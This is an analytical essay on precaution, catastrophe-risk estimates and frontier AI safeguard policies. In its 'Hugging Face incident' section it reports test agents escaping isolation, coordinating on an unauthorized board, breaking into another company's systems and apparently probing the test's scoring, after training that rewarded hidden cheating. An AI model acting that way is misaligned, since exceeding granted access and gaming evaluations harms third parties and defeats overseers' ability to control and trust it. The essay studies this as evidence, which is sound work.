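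The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a panel's answers to a different question, given in May and June 2026. The panel estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of the world's people within some five-year period. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected estimates from individuals, including Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic. The table also includes figures from the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament. "Superforecasters" are people with unusually good records of predicting events.

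| Who made the estimate | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar loss of power | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | Median 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | Median 10% |
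| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction within ten years | Over 10% |

Estimates vary partly because surveys ask different questions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe within five years, but $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe. Estimates also vary with who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer from an audience at Harvard was between 40% and 60%, on a question adapted from one that AI researchers had answered with 5% in 2023. People who attend a talk on AI and extinction are more likely to be worried about it already.

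The AI Impacts survey has the same problem in a milder form, since only about 10% of the people it invited responded. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, declined to take part in an earlier round because he thought many questions assumed the viewpoint of people who fear extinction. The respondents also expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not expect full automation of every occupation until 2098, although the two descriptions sound like nearly the same event. If wording can move an answer by 56 years, an estimate of a 10% chance of extinction may not be very stable either.

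According to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that nobody knows how to estimate that chance.

### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore such probabilities. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events or by using a model that people have reason to trust. Both methods work for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. There are no similar events or established theory for extinction by AI, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment. In the 2022 tournament, participants' judgments differed by a factor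 of 100 or more, even after they had spent months trying to persuade each other.

A good record on other questions doesn't help much, they argue. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of everything, but one never goes below 1%. If they predict events of every degree of likelihood, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show by a common scoring rule that the other is better. This example overstates the difficulty, because one could test them on rare events alone. Someone who says 1% about a thousand events that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance will expect ten to happen and see about one. But that test requires a thousand events that resemble the one in question, and for extinction there are none. The same difficulty weakens *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus that defends probabilities partly because they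 let people track who predicts AI progress accurately.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, Gardiner's condition about unreliable probabilities holds, which helps the case for maximin. They conclude the opposite, that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk of extinction, and adopt policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader commenting on the essay points out that uncertainty applies in both directions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

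Their better argument is political. They think a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants a restriction has the burden of proof. The Statement puts that burden on developers. When nobody knows the odds, whichever side has to prove its case will lose, so much of the dispute about the numbers is about who should have to prove their case. A liberal state has to justify its restrictions, but it also stops companies from exposing the public to serious dangers without consent, and developers are asking everyone else to bear the risk.

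A November 2026 essay in the *Breakthrough Journal* criticizes talk of "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, on different grounds. Its two writers, who have long argued against apocalyptic claims in environmental politics, say they have no special expertise in AI. In their experience, seemingly precise estimates of catastrophe depend on assumptions that few people examine. They want analysts to trace each path to disaster step by step, and expect the new risks to look more like familiar ones than either side admits.

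### Asking insurers for a price

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do something like this. One team would write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes. A separate group of insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely each scenario was and how much damage it would do, and the two groups would repeat the exercise regularly.

American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. A federal program asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive cesium over Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday, with a stated wind speed and direction. The insurers could work out which of the properties they covered were in its path, even though no such attack has happened.

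In the simplest version of the model, the total loss over t years is the sum of the losses from each catastrophe:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of catastrophes in that time, and each Z is the size of one loss. If catastrophes arrive at a rate of λ a year, the average total loss is λt times the average size of a loss. Suppose the underwriters give a $500 billion cyberattack a 1 in 1,000 chance each year and a $5 trillion pandemic a 1 in 10,000 chance. Each adds $500 million to the expected yearly loss, though an analyst who looked only at past AI disasters would estimate both contributions as zero.

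Carpenter and colleagues think AI is harder to assess than ordinary Knightian uncertainty, because people can't even list everything that might go wrong. Writing more stories reduces the number of possibilities nobody has imagined. Keeping the writers and underwriters apart is sensible, since people who invent a disaster may become attached to it. But detail can mislead, because people often find a vivid story more likely than a vaguer event that includes it.

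This would be a real improvement on asking researchers for an estimate when an insurer might have to pay for the damage. It is much less useful for extinction. An insurer that prices hurricane coverage too low loses money and learns from it, but it would never pay a claim for extinction, so it would have no losses to learn from.

The condition about unreliable probabilities therefore seems to hold, at least for extinction. But people still have some evidence, and some of the best is what happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

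### The Hugging Face incident

While OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the researchers running the test did not know about the break-in at the time. The research group METR investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The main purpose seemed to be learning how the test's scoring worked.

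People who fear a loss of control saw this as a small version of what they had predicted. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) explains their reasoning. AI systems may take dangerous or illegal steps to reach the goals people give them, and the possible harm grows as people let the systems make more decisions.

An essay in the Breakthrough Journal gives a less alarming explanation. Training had rewarded undetected cheating, so the models learned to cheat and hide it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power, confined them poorly, and turned off the safeguards it uses in its products. On this view, the agents had no will of their own and were repeating tricks that human hackers have used for decades. The essay adds that every prominent incident has involved models in tests designed to push them to their limits,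 as test pilots do with prototype aircraft. It also says there is no clear evidence of dangerous behavior in commercial models with reasonable safeguards.

These two accounts are mostly compatible. The fear of losing control depends on training producing behavior that the developers didn't want and failed to notice, not on AI systems having wills of their own. The skeptics' explanation describes such a case. Their point about commercial products is also a weak objection to the Statement, which is about development, because a superintelligent system would exist inside a company, in training and tests, before it became a product.

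The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. It shows that agents can coordinate and escape from poor confinement, but killing everyone would take many further steps. The Breakthrough Journal describes a 2025 RAND Corporation study of ways AI might cause extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because there are too few working warheads to kill everyone, but it found extinction plausible if an AI secretly manufactured huge quantities of powerful greenhouse gases. The essay reasonably argues that an AI with that much hidden industrial capacity could also build more warheads. It adds that extinction is the wrong standard, since a nuclear war that killed billions would be unthinkable too.

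A serious loss of control now passes Resnik's test for a plausible threat, since the incident is at least a small precedent. Smaller disasters also look credible. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. Extinction is more doubtful, but it is hard to dismiss as a mere story when some of the people building the technology think it could happen.

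### What the gains are worth

Gardiner's condition about gains is the hardest one to meet. Sunstein denies that it holds for AI because the benefits could be so large, and Bengio also thinks that advanced systems could help solve major global problems. FLI answers that people can have most of the benefits from controllable AI tools designed for medicine, energy or education. If so, people would lose less from a prohibition, just as a country with fortified food loses less by refusing golden rice. They would give up only what superintelligence could add to those tools, though nobody knows how much that would be.

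The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for growth, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year, and society can stop using it at any time. After T years, consumption is e^(0.1T) times its starting level and the chance that people are still alive is e^(−0.01T). Society should continue as long as

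g × u′(c)c > δ × u(c)

where g is the growth rate, δ the yearly risk, c consumption, u(c) the utility of being alive at that level of consumption, and u′(c) marginal utility. The left side is what people gain from another year of growth, and the right side is what they lose on average from another year of danger. They should stop when u(c)/(u′(c)c) reaches g/δ, which is 10 in this example. That ratio is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, and it rises as people get richer. How fast it rises depends on γ, the same measure of risk aversion that appears in the models of climate damage.

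| Risk aversion γ | Years of using AI | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.4% |

When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. When γ is 2 or 3, extra wealth soon adds very little utility, and people who already live well have a lot to lose.

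Risk aversion affects when society should stop but not whether it should start. The ratio is 6 today, so starting is worthwhile only if g/δ is above 6, which requires a yearly risk below about 1.7%. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% over a decade is slightly more than 1% a year. At 2% a year, the society in this model should never begin, whatever its γ. The same is true at 1% a year if AI brings growth of only 5%.

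With γ at 2, utility can never rise more than one-sixth above its present level, so nobody should accept more than a 14% chance of extinction, even to become infinitely rich instantly. With γ at 3, the limit is just under 8%. When people know only a range of values, Sunstein recommends break-even analysis, which means checking whether every value in the range leads to the same choice. That doesn't settle the matter here, because the researchers' median of 10% falls between the two limits, while the superforecasters' 0.38% is far below both.

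The answer also depends on who is choosing, as it did with golden rice. If γ is 2, people who consume half as much as the average person in the example should continue for about 11 years and accept an 11% risk, because growth is worth more to them. Longer lives would also raise the acceptable risk, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. If superintelligence doubled everyone's remaining years and changed nothing else, people who counted only their own years would accept any risk up to 50%.

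In Jones's example, however, a society that stops gives up further growth permanently. The Statement would let development resume once its conditions were met. If that took ten years, people would lose ten years of benefits and could still have the rest. If scientists never reached a consensus, or if a long halt proved hard to reverse, the loss would be close to the permanent one in the model.

So Gardiner's condition fails as he wrote it, because people do care about these gains. Sunstein nevertheless ends his essay by calling strong protective measures reasonable when the odds of a catastrophe are unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He includes AI among his examples. He writes that such measures help us sleep at night, and that if we take too many precautions, "so be it". This is surprising, since he has just explained how much we can lose by taking precautions. His conclusion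 is easier to accept for inspections and testing than for a prohibition.

### The worst cases of a prohibition

Maximin can recommend a prohibition only if the prohibition's worst outcome is better than extinction. But a government or company might continue in secret despite the ban, with fewer outside experts checking its work, and build a superintelligent system less carefully than the developers who obeyed would have. If that could also end in extinction, prohibiting and not prohibiting have the same worst outcome, and maximin doesn't favor either.

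Enforcement could be dangerous as well. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to use air strikes to destroy data centers that break the rules. Striking a data center that belonged to a nuclear power might start a war. Milder enforcement would still need inspectors with access to the world's largest computers, and whoever controlled the inspectors would have a good deal of power.

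Superintelligence could also concentrate power, perhaps far more. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts estimated a more than 10% chance that the centralization of power would have catastrophic results within five years, even with practical safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert thought rapid AI progress would mean a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies become authoritarian by 2040. Someone who fears tyranny therefore has reasons to worry about both prohibiting superintelligence and allowing it.

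A prohibition might also leave people exposed to a pandemic or a war that superintelligence would have prevented. The panel's median expert estimated that AI would account for only about 30% of the risk of global catastrophe if AI progress were slow. A prohibition would do nothing to reduce the other dangers, which make up the remaining 70%.

Because the worst cases overlap, the choice depends on which option makes a catastrophe less likely. Suppose the chance is p if development continues openly. With a prohibition, let q be the chance that someone evades it and r the chance that their system then causes a catastrophe, and let a be the chance of a catastrophe that superintelligence would have averted. The prohibition makes people safer if

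qr + a < p

If p is 10%, r is 30% because secret developers are careless, and a is 2%, the prohibition helps as long as the chance of evasion is below about 27%. If p is 1%, the prohibition makes matters worse even if nobody evades it, because the 2% loss already exceeds p. These numbers are invented, and no survey has supplied real ones. An estimate of p(doom) doesn't measure how much a particular policy would change it. Nordhaus found the same gap in the dismal theorem.

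The inequality does show what the two sides should argue about. Training the largest models currently takes enormous data centers, which are hard to hide, so evasion might be fairly unlikely at first. Evasion would get easier if researchers found ways to train powerful systems on fewer chips. A treaty that the main AI powers wanted would also be much easier to enforce than one that some of them resented.

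### How much probability lies at extinction

If we count only people alive today, fat tails do not make these estimates unnecessary, though some defenders of precaution might hope they do. Weitzman's dismal theorem needs losses that can grow without limit, and here no loss can exceed the death of everyone. The shape of the tail therefore matters much less than the probability of extinction.

With 8 billion people, a 0.38% chance of extinction amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, and a 10% chance to 800 million. A 10% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity adds 80 million, the same as a 1% chance of extinction. The dismal theorem adds very little here, because the calculation still requires the probability of extinction.

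The result changes if we count everyone who might live in the future. If there could be 10¹⁶ of them, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save 10 million expected lives. Almost any precaution would then seem worthwhile, which is the problem of Pascal's mugger again. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager and object to it. The reasoning also fails to support a prohibition in particular, because nobody can rule out that enforcing one would raise the chance of extinction by one in a billion.

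Supporters of the Statement don't need such enormous numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say a 1% risk to billions of living people would have drastic implications for policy, which is why they attack the estimates so strongly.

### One model at a time

A government could accept all of this and still never find the right moment to act. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses an argument from the philosopher Johanna Thoma to explain why. A precautionary principle applies to choices with a high enough chance of very serious harm, but it doesn't specify whether a "choice" is the release of one AI system or the whole series of releases.

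Suppose a government blocks anything with more than a 1% chance of causing extinction, and each new model adds 0.1%. A regulator who reviews the models one at a time will approve them all, since each brings large benefits at a small risk. After 200 models, the total chance of extinction is about 18%. A regulator who considered the whole series at the start would have stopped it. Taleb and colleagues used the same arithmetic for repeated risks of ruin, but Vredenburgh concludes from it that the principle recommends developing AI when the models are considered one at a time and caution when they are considered as a series. Nothing in the principle, she argues, determines which description is correct.

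Watching for the point at which the total becomes too high doesn't help, because the threshold is probably vague and one more model never seems to make the difference. Vredenburgh expects politicians to take the narrow view, as they often have with climate change.

The Statement can be read as an answer to this problem, because its limit is based on where the series leads and is set before superintelligence. But the limit is vague too. A company could release a series of slightly better models and claim each time that the latest one wasn't superintelligent, and the difference between "most" and "essentially all" cognitive tasks leaves plenty of room for argument.

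The line also wouldn't stop every route to catastrophe. Vredenburgh borrows the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, where one event causes the disaster, and accumulative ones, where society slowly becomes fragile. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks kept less and less cash in reserve, and nothing seemed wrong until a shock brought many of them down. If governments, armies and companies all came to depend on connected AI systems, a similar shock could do much more damage. None of those systems would have to be superintelligent, so the Statement would permit them. Vredenburgh suggests finding ways to measure how vulnerable society has become, much as central banks now test whether banks could survive a crisis.

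Vredenburgh is responding to the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who think that an accident is more likely than careful reflection to produce a ban on dangerous AI. She agrees but finds little comfort in this. The accident would have to be bad enough to change people's minds but small enough to survive, and a regulator who relaxed safety rules hoping for such an accident would be using its victims as a means to an end. So far the Hugging Face incident has led to temporary pauses but not a ban.

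Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges governments to act, without waiting for an accident. They regard the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, and combine it with the right to life, which requires states to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them. They conclude that states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, since experts generally agree that this risk is above zero.

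A risk above zero is a very weak test, because almost any activity would meet it. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the exact content of the precautionary principle. Even if a court accepted their argument, states would have a duty to reduce the risk, not to prohibit superintelligence. A state could claim to have met that duty by reviewing each new model separately and approving them all.

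## AI safeguards triggered when a danger cannot be ruled out

The Statement on Superintelligence would stop development until scientists agree that it is safe. Anthropic and OpenAI already use a milder rule of the same kind. When their tests can't rule out that a new model has a particular dangerous ability, they treat it as if it had that ability and add safeguards before releasing it.

Requiring safeguards whenever a danger cannot be ruled out is a worst-case rule, because a company following it asks only whether the evidence rules out the danger, not how likely the danger is. But the rule is much less strict than maximin, which would probably keep a model off the market altogether. The rule also lets the company dismiss dangers that its tests rule out.

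### Two precautions in biology

Anthropic first used the rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy defines AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter protections than the last. A model needs the third level, ASL-3, once it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 but said in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company wasn't sure it could rule out that the model would help a novice terrorist.

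Anthropic had given groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Graders gave an average score of 25% to people who had only the internet and 63% to people who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic considered the risk acceptable if the model multiplied scores by up to 2.8, and significantly higher if it multiplied them by five or more. Opus 4 was below the 2.8 limit, and every participant made critical mistakes, but the company thought the result was too close to the limit to rule out ASL-3.

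That was reasonable with so few participants, since the ratio would have been above 2.8 if the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%. The trial was also better suited to clearing a model than to showing that it was dangerous. With the internet group at 25%, even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high, so the ratio could not have reached five.

Other tests gave mixed results. On one long virology task, Opus 4 scored 0.83, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign of ASL-3 ability. On a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat the experts on 17, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg question whether such tests measure the real danger.

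Anthropic also had reasons for the decision besides the test results. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided after its previous model to put stronger safeguards on the next one, even if nobody had shown that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready early and expected to improve them through use. Those benefits don't depend on whether Opus 4 was dangerous.

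The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' questions and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, and used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. It accepted that the safeguards would require "moderate" additional computing and block some legitimate questions, though organizations it had vetted could get exemptions. It said it might remove the safeguards if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

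OpenAI made a similar decision two months later for ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks by itself. OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that the company had no definitive evidence that the system could do this but would treat it as High anyway.

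The agent correctly answered four of ten hard biology questions that required searching the literature, compared with an average of 1.5 for an earlier model. Seven experts who tried a version without safeguards thought it could greatly help graduate students who already had laboratory experience. They also found mistakes that could delay a semi-experienced user by months, and thought beginners would still need practical skills.

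OpenAI added that each recent improvement might look minor, but that several together could take a model across the threshold. This partly answers Vredenburgh's worry about regulators who approve models one at a time, because OpenAI was judging the whole series of improvements.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025), the safeguards included refusing requests that might be meant to help produce a bioweapon and flagging suspicious ones for expert review. A filter that broad is likely to also turn away some students and researchers. In the *GPT-5* system card, OpenAI gave the same reason for treating that model, its next major one, as High.

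### What novices did in a laboratory

Producing a virus is much harder than writing a plan for one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with the laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models, including Opus 4. The classifiers were off. Over eight weeks, the participants tried to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Their only instruction was safety training and a short course on using AI.

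Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The AI group had particular trouble assembling DNA, because the models often gave them incorrect sequences.

The AI group did better on some other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. More of them also got through 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After the trial, the researchers combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. But the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have modestly reduced the chance of success or substantially increased it.

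The trial was too small to settle the question. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Success rates were lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case, because newer models and users with more practice may do better. But the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which real attackers would have to obtain themselves.

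### False alarm or insurance?

The trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 did not give most novices much practical help. The biology precautions therefore look like a false alarm, in the sense that the feared ability was probably absent. That doesn't make them a mistake, because the trial hadn't begun when Anthropic released Opus 4.

Even the trial's result might not have changed the right decision. Suppose the company had thought there was a 10% chance that its model tripled a novice's odds of success, and otherwise expected no effect. A trial like this one would miss a tripling 27% of the time and, if the model had no effect, would show no significant improvement about 95% of the time. After seeing no significant improvement, the company should lower its estimate from 10% to about 3%.

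Whether 3% is low enough to remove the safeguards depends on how much they cost and how much harm they prevent. Suppose they cost $100 million a year and a disaster would do $1 trillion in damage. They're worthwhile if they lower the yearly chance of a disaster by more than 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that a model that tripled the odds would lead to a disaster in 1% of years, and that the safeguards would prevent half of those disasters. Then they lower the yearly chance by 5 in 10,000 before the trial and 1.5 in 10,000 after it, so they're worthwhile both times. If the 1% were 0.1%, they wouldn't be worthwhile even before the trial. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates to replace them.

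The absence of a biological attack wouldn't show whether the safeguards were needed either, because it could mean that the models were harmless, that the safeguards worked, or that nobody capable had tried. The trial is better evidence because the classifiers were off, but volunteers paid by the hour may not resemble the few people who would persist with a real attack.

In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. By the time it had a model this capable, Anthropic had been running and improving its classifiers for about a year, which makes its other reason for acting early look sensible. The finding about Mythos 5 doesn't show that Opus 4 could have helped novices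 a year earlier.

### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

In February 2026, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* announced OpenAI's first launch of a model that it treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. On August 7, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the next level, Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls.

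On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra*. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to its full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. This also hinders people who defend computer systems, because finding a weakness to repair takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit.

In this case, OpenAI took 25 days to go from being unable to rule out a danger to saying that it was present. If it had waited for proof, its staff would have spent those weeks working under weaker controls. But a single correct warning or apparent false alarm doesn't prove whether the rule is good. A company that called every model Critical would also have been right about Astra. To judge the rule, one would need to know how often it leads to unnecessary safeguards, how often it misses a real danger, and how serious each kind of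 mistake is. OpenAI also made both judgments itself, so the second is weaker confirmation than an independent finding would be.

### Wrongly blocking and wrongly allowing

A regulator can wrongly block a harmless technology or wrongly allow a harmful one. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Lancaster University economist Kaivanto (2025) weighs these mistakes using signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed to study decisions based on noisy evidence. The smoke alarm threshold applies to a known probability of danger, whereas Kaivanto's model also includes how well the available tests can tell harmful technologies from harmless ones.

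Suppose that harmless models score 0 on average in a test of dangerous abilities and dangerous ones score d′, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The regulator should take the precaution when a model scores above

x* = d′/2 + ln(R)/d′

R is the expected loss from wrongly blocking the model divided by the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. The first is the loss from blocking a harmless model multiplied by the probability, before the test, that the model is harmless. The second is the loss from allowing a dangerous model multiplied by the probability, before the test, that the model is dangerous.

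For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that allowing a dangerous model causes a loss of 1,000. If the model is harmless, a filter causes a loss of 1 and a long delay causes a loss of 100. The table shows how many harmless models would avoid each precaution if the regulator used the best cutoff.

| Quality of the test (d′) | Harmless models that avoid the filter | Harmless models that avoid the delay |
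|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost none | 65% |
| 2 | 9% | 83% |
| 3 | 47% | 93% |

When the test is poor, the regulator should require the filter whatever the result, because no realistic score would be reassuring enough. This is close to what Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. With a better test, many harmless models could do without the filter, so whether a danger can be ruled out depends partly on the quality of the tests. Requiring safeguards when a danger cannot be ruled out also gives companies a reason to improve their tests, though it may tempt them to choose tests that are easy to pass.

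The same doubt doesn't justify delaying a model. With the poorest test, the best cutoff for delay would let through 27% of dangerous models, because delaying harmless ones costs so much. Kaivanto argues that we must specify a precaution before we can decide whether it is justified. The regulator should block a model when the expected cost of wrongly blocking it is low enough relative to that of wrongly allowing it, and approve the model when that relative cost is high enough. In between, where more evidence could change the decision, the regulator should wait and monitor.

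For that middle range, Kaivanto favors regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a product for a limited time and on a small scale while officials watch. A small trial limits the damage if allowing the product was a mistake, and companies and officials both learn more about the costs.

The model is of little use when people don't trust the tests at all. If they think d′ is zero, meaning the tests can't distinguish dangerous technology from safe technology, they will decide based on which mistake they think would be worse. Those who fear the technology will want to block it, those who hope for its benefits will want to approve it, and no test result will change their minds. Even when the tests are useful, opposing groups will disagree about how bad each mistake would be.

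Kaivanto also thinks sandboxes are unsuitable for general-purpose AI models, because the models' possible uses are too varied for anyone to identify the costs credibly. This is a serious objection to judging a whole model by one calculation. It is weaker against a filter that blocks only a narrow range of information about biological weapons, since people can at least say what the filter is meant to prevent and whom it inconveniences. Cybersecurity is a harder case, because defenders need much of the same information as attackers.

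### When competitors don't follow the rule

A company can adopt filters alone without much disadvantage, but pausing alone may set it back too much, because it can lose its lead. Anthropic's policy nevertheless originally included a pause. According to its 2025 report on ASL-3, the company was committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

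Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

There is a worst-case argument for this change. Suppose Anthropic's next system would carry a 2% chance of catastrophe and a rival's would carry 5%, and only the first system finished matters. If both companies continue and are equally likely to finish first, the risk is 3.5%. If Anthropic stops alone, the risk rises to 5%. If both stop until they can build a system with a 1% risk, the risk falls to 1%.

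So the careful company may do harm by stopping alone, even though everyone would be safer if both stopped. But each company can believe it is the careful one, and at least one must be wrong. A rule that applies only to a company with a comfortable lead also gives no protection in a close race, when companies have the strongest reasons to skimp on safety. Kaivanto cites a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which teams racing to build AI neglect safety to improve their chances of winning.

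The revision left the decision to pause more to Anthropic's judgment at the time, when the pressure to continue would be greatest. It still allowed pauses, and the company suspended some of its riskier training that August.

The company had changed its commitments before. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the EA Forum, the company promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Opus 4 under ASL-3, its policy had no public definition of ASL-4, although the company said it had ruled out that the model needed that level. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

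Some changes are sensible, since a company that learns more about a danger should be able to correct its thresholds. But outsiders can't easily tell a correction from a retreat when the company writes the rule, runs the tests and interprets the results. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of OpenAI's safeguards, argues that the company's security standard is too vague for outsiders to disprove a claim that it has been met. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quotes the newsletter Transformer as saying that humanity is "relying on the good graces of AI companies" to apply such safeguards.
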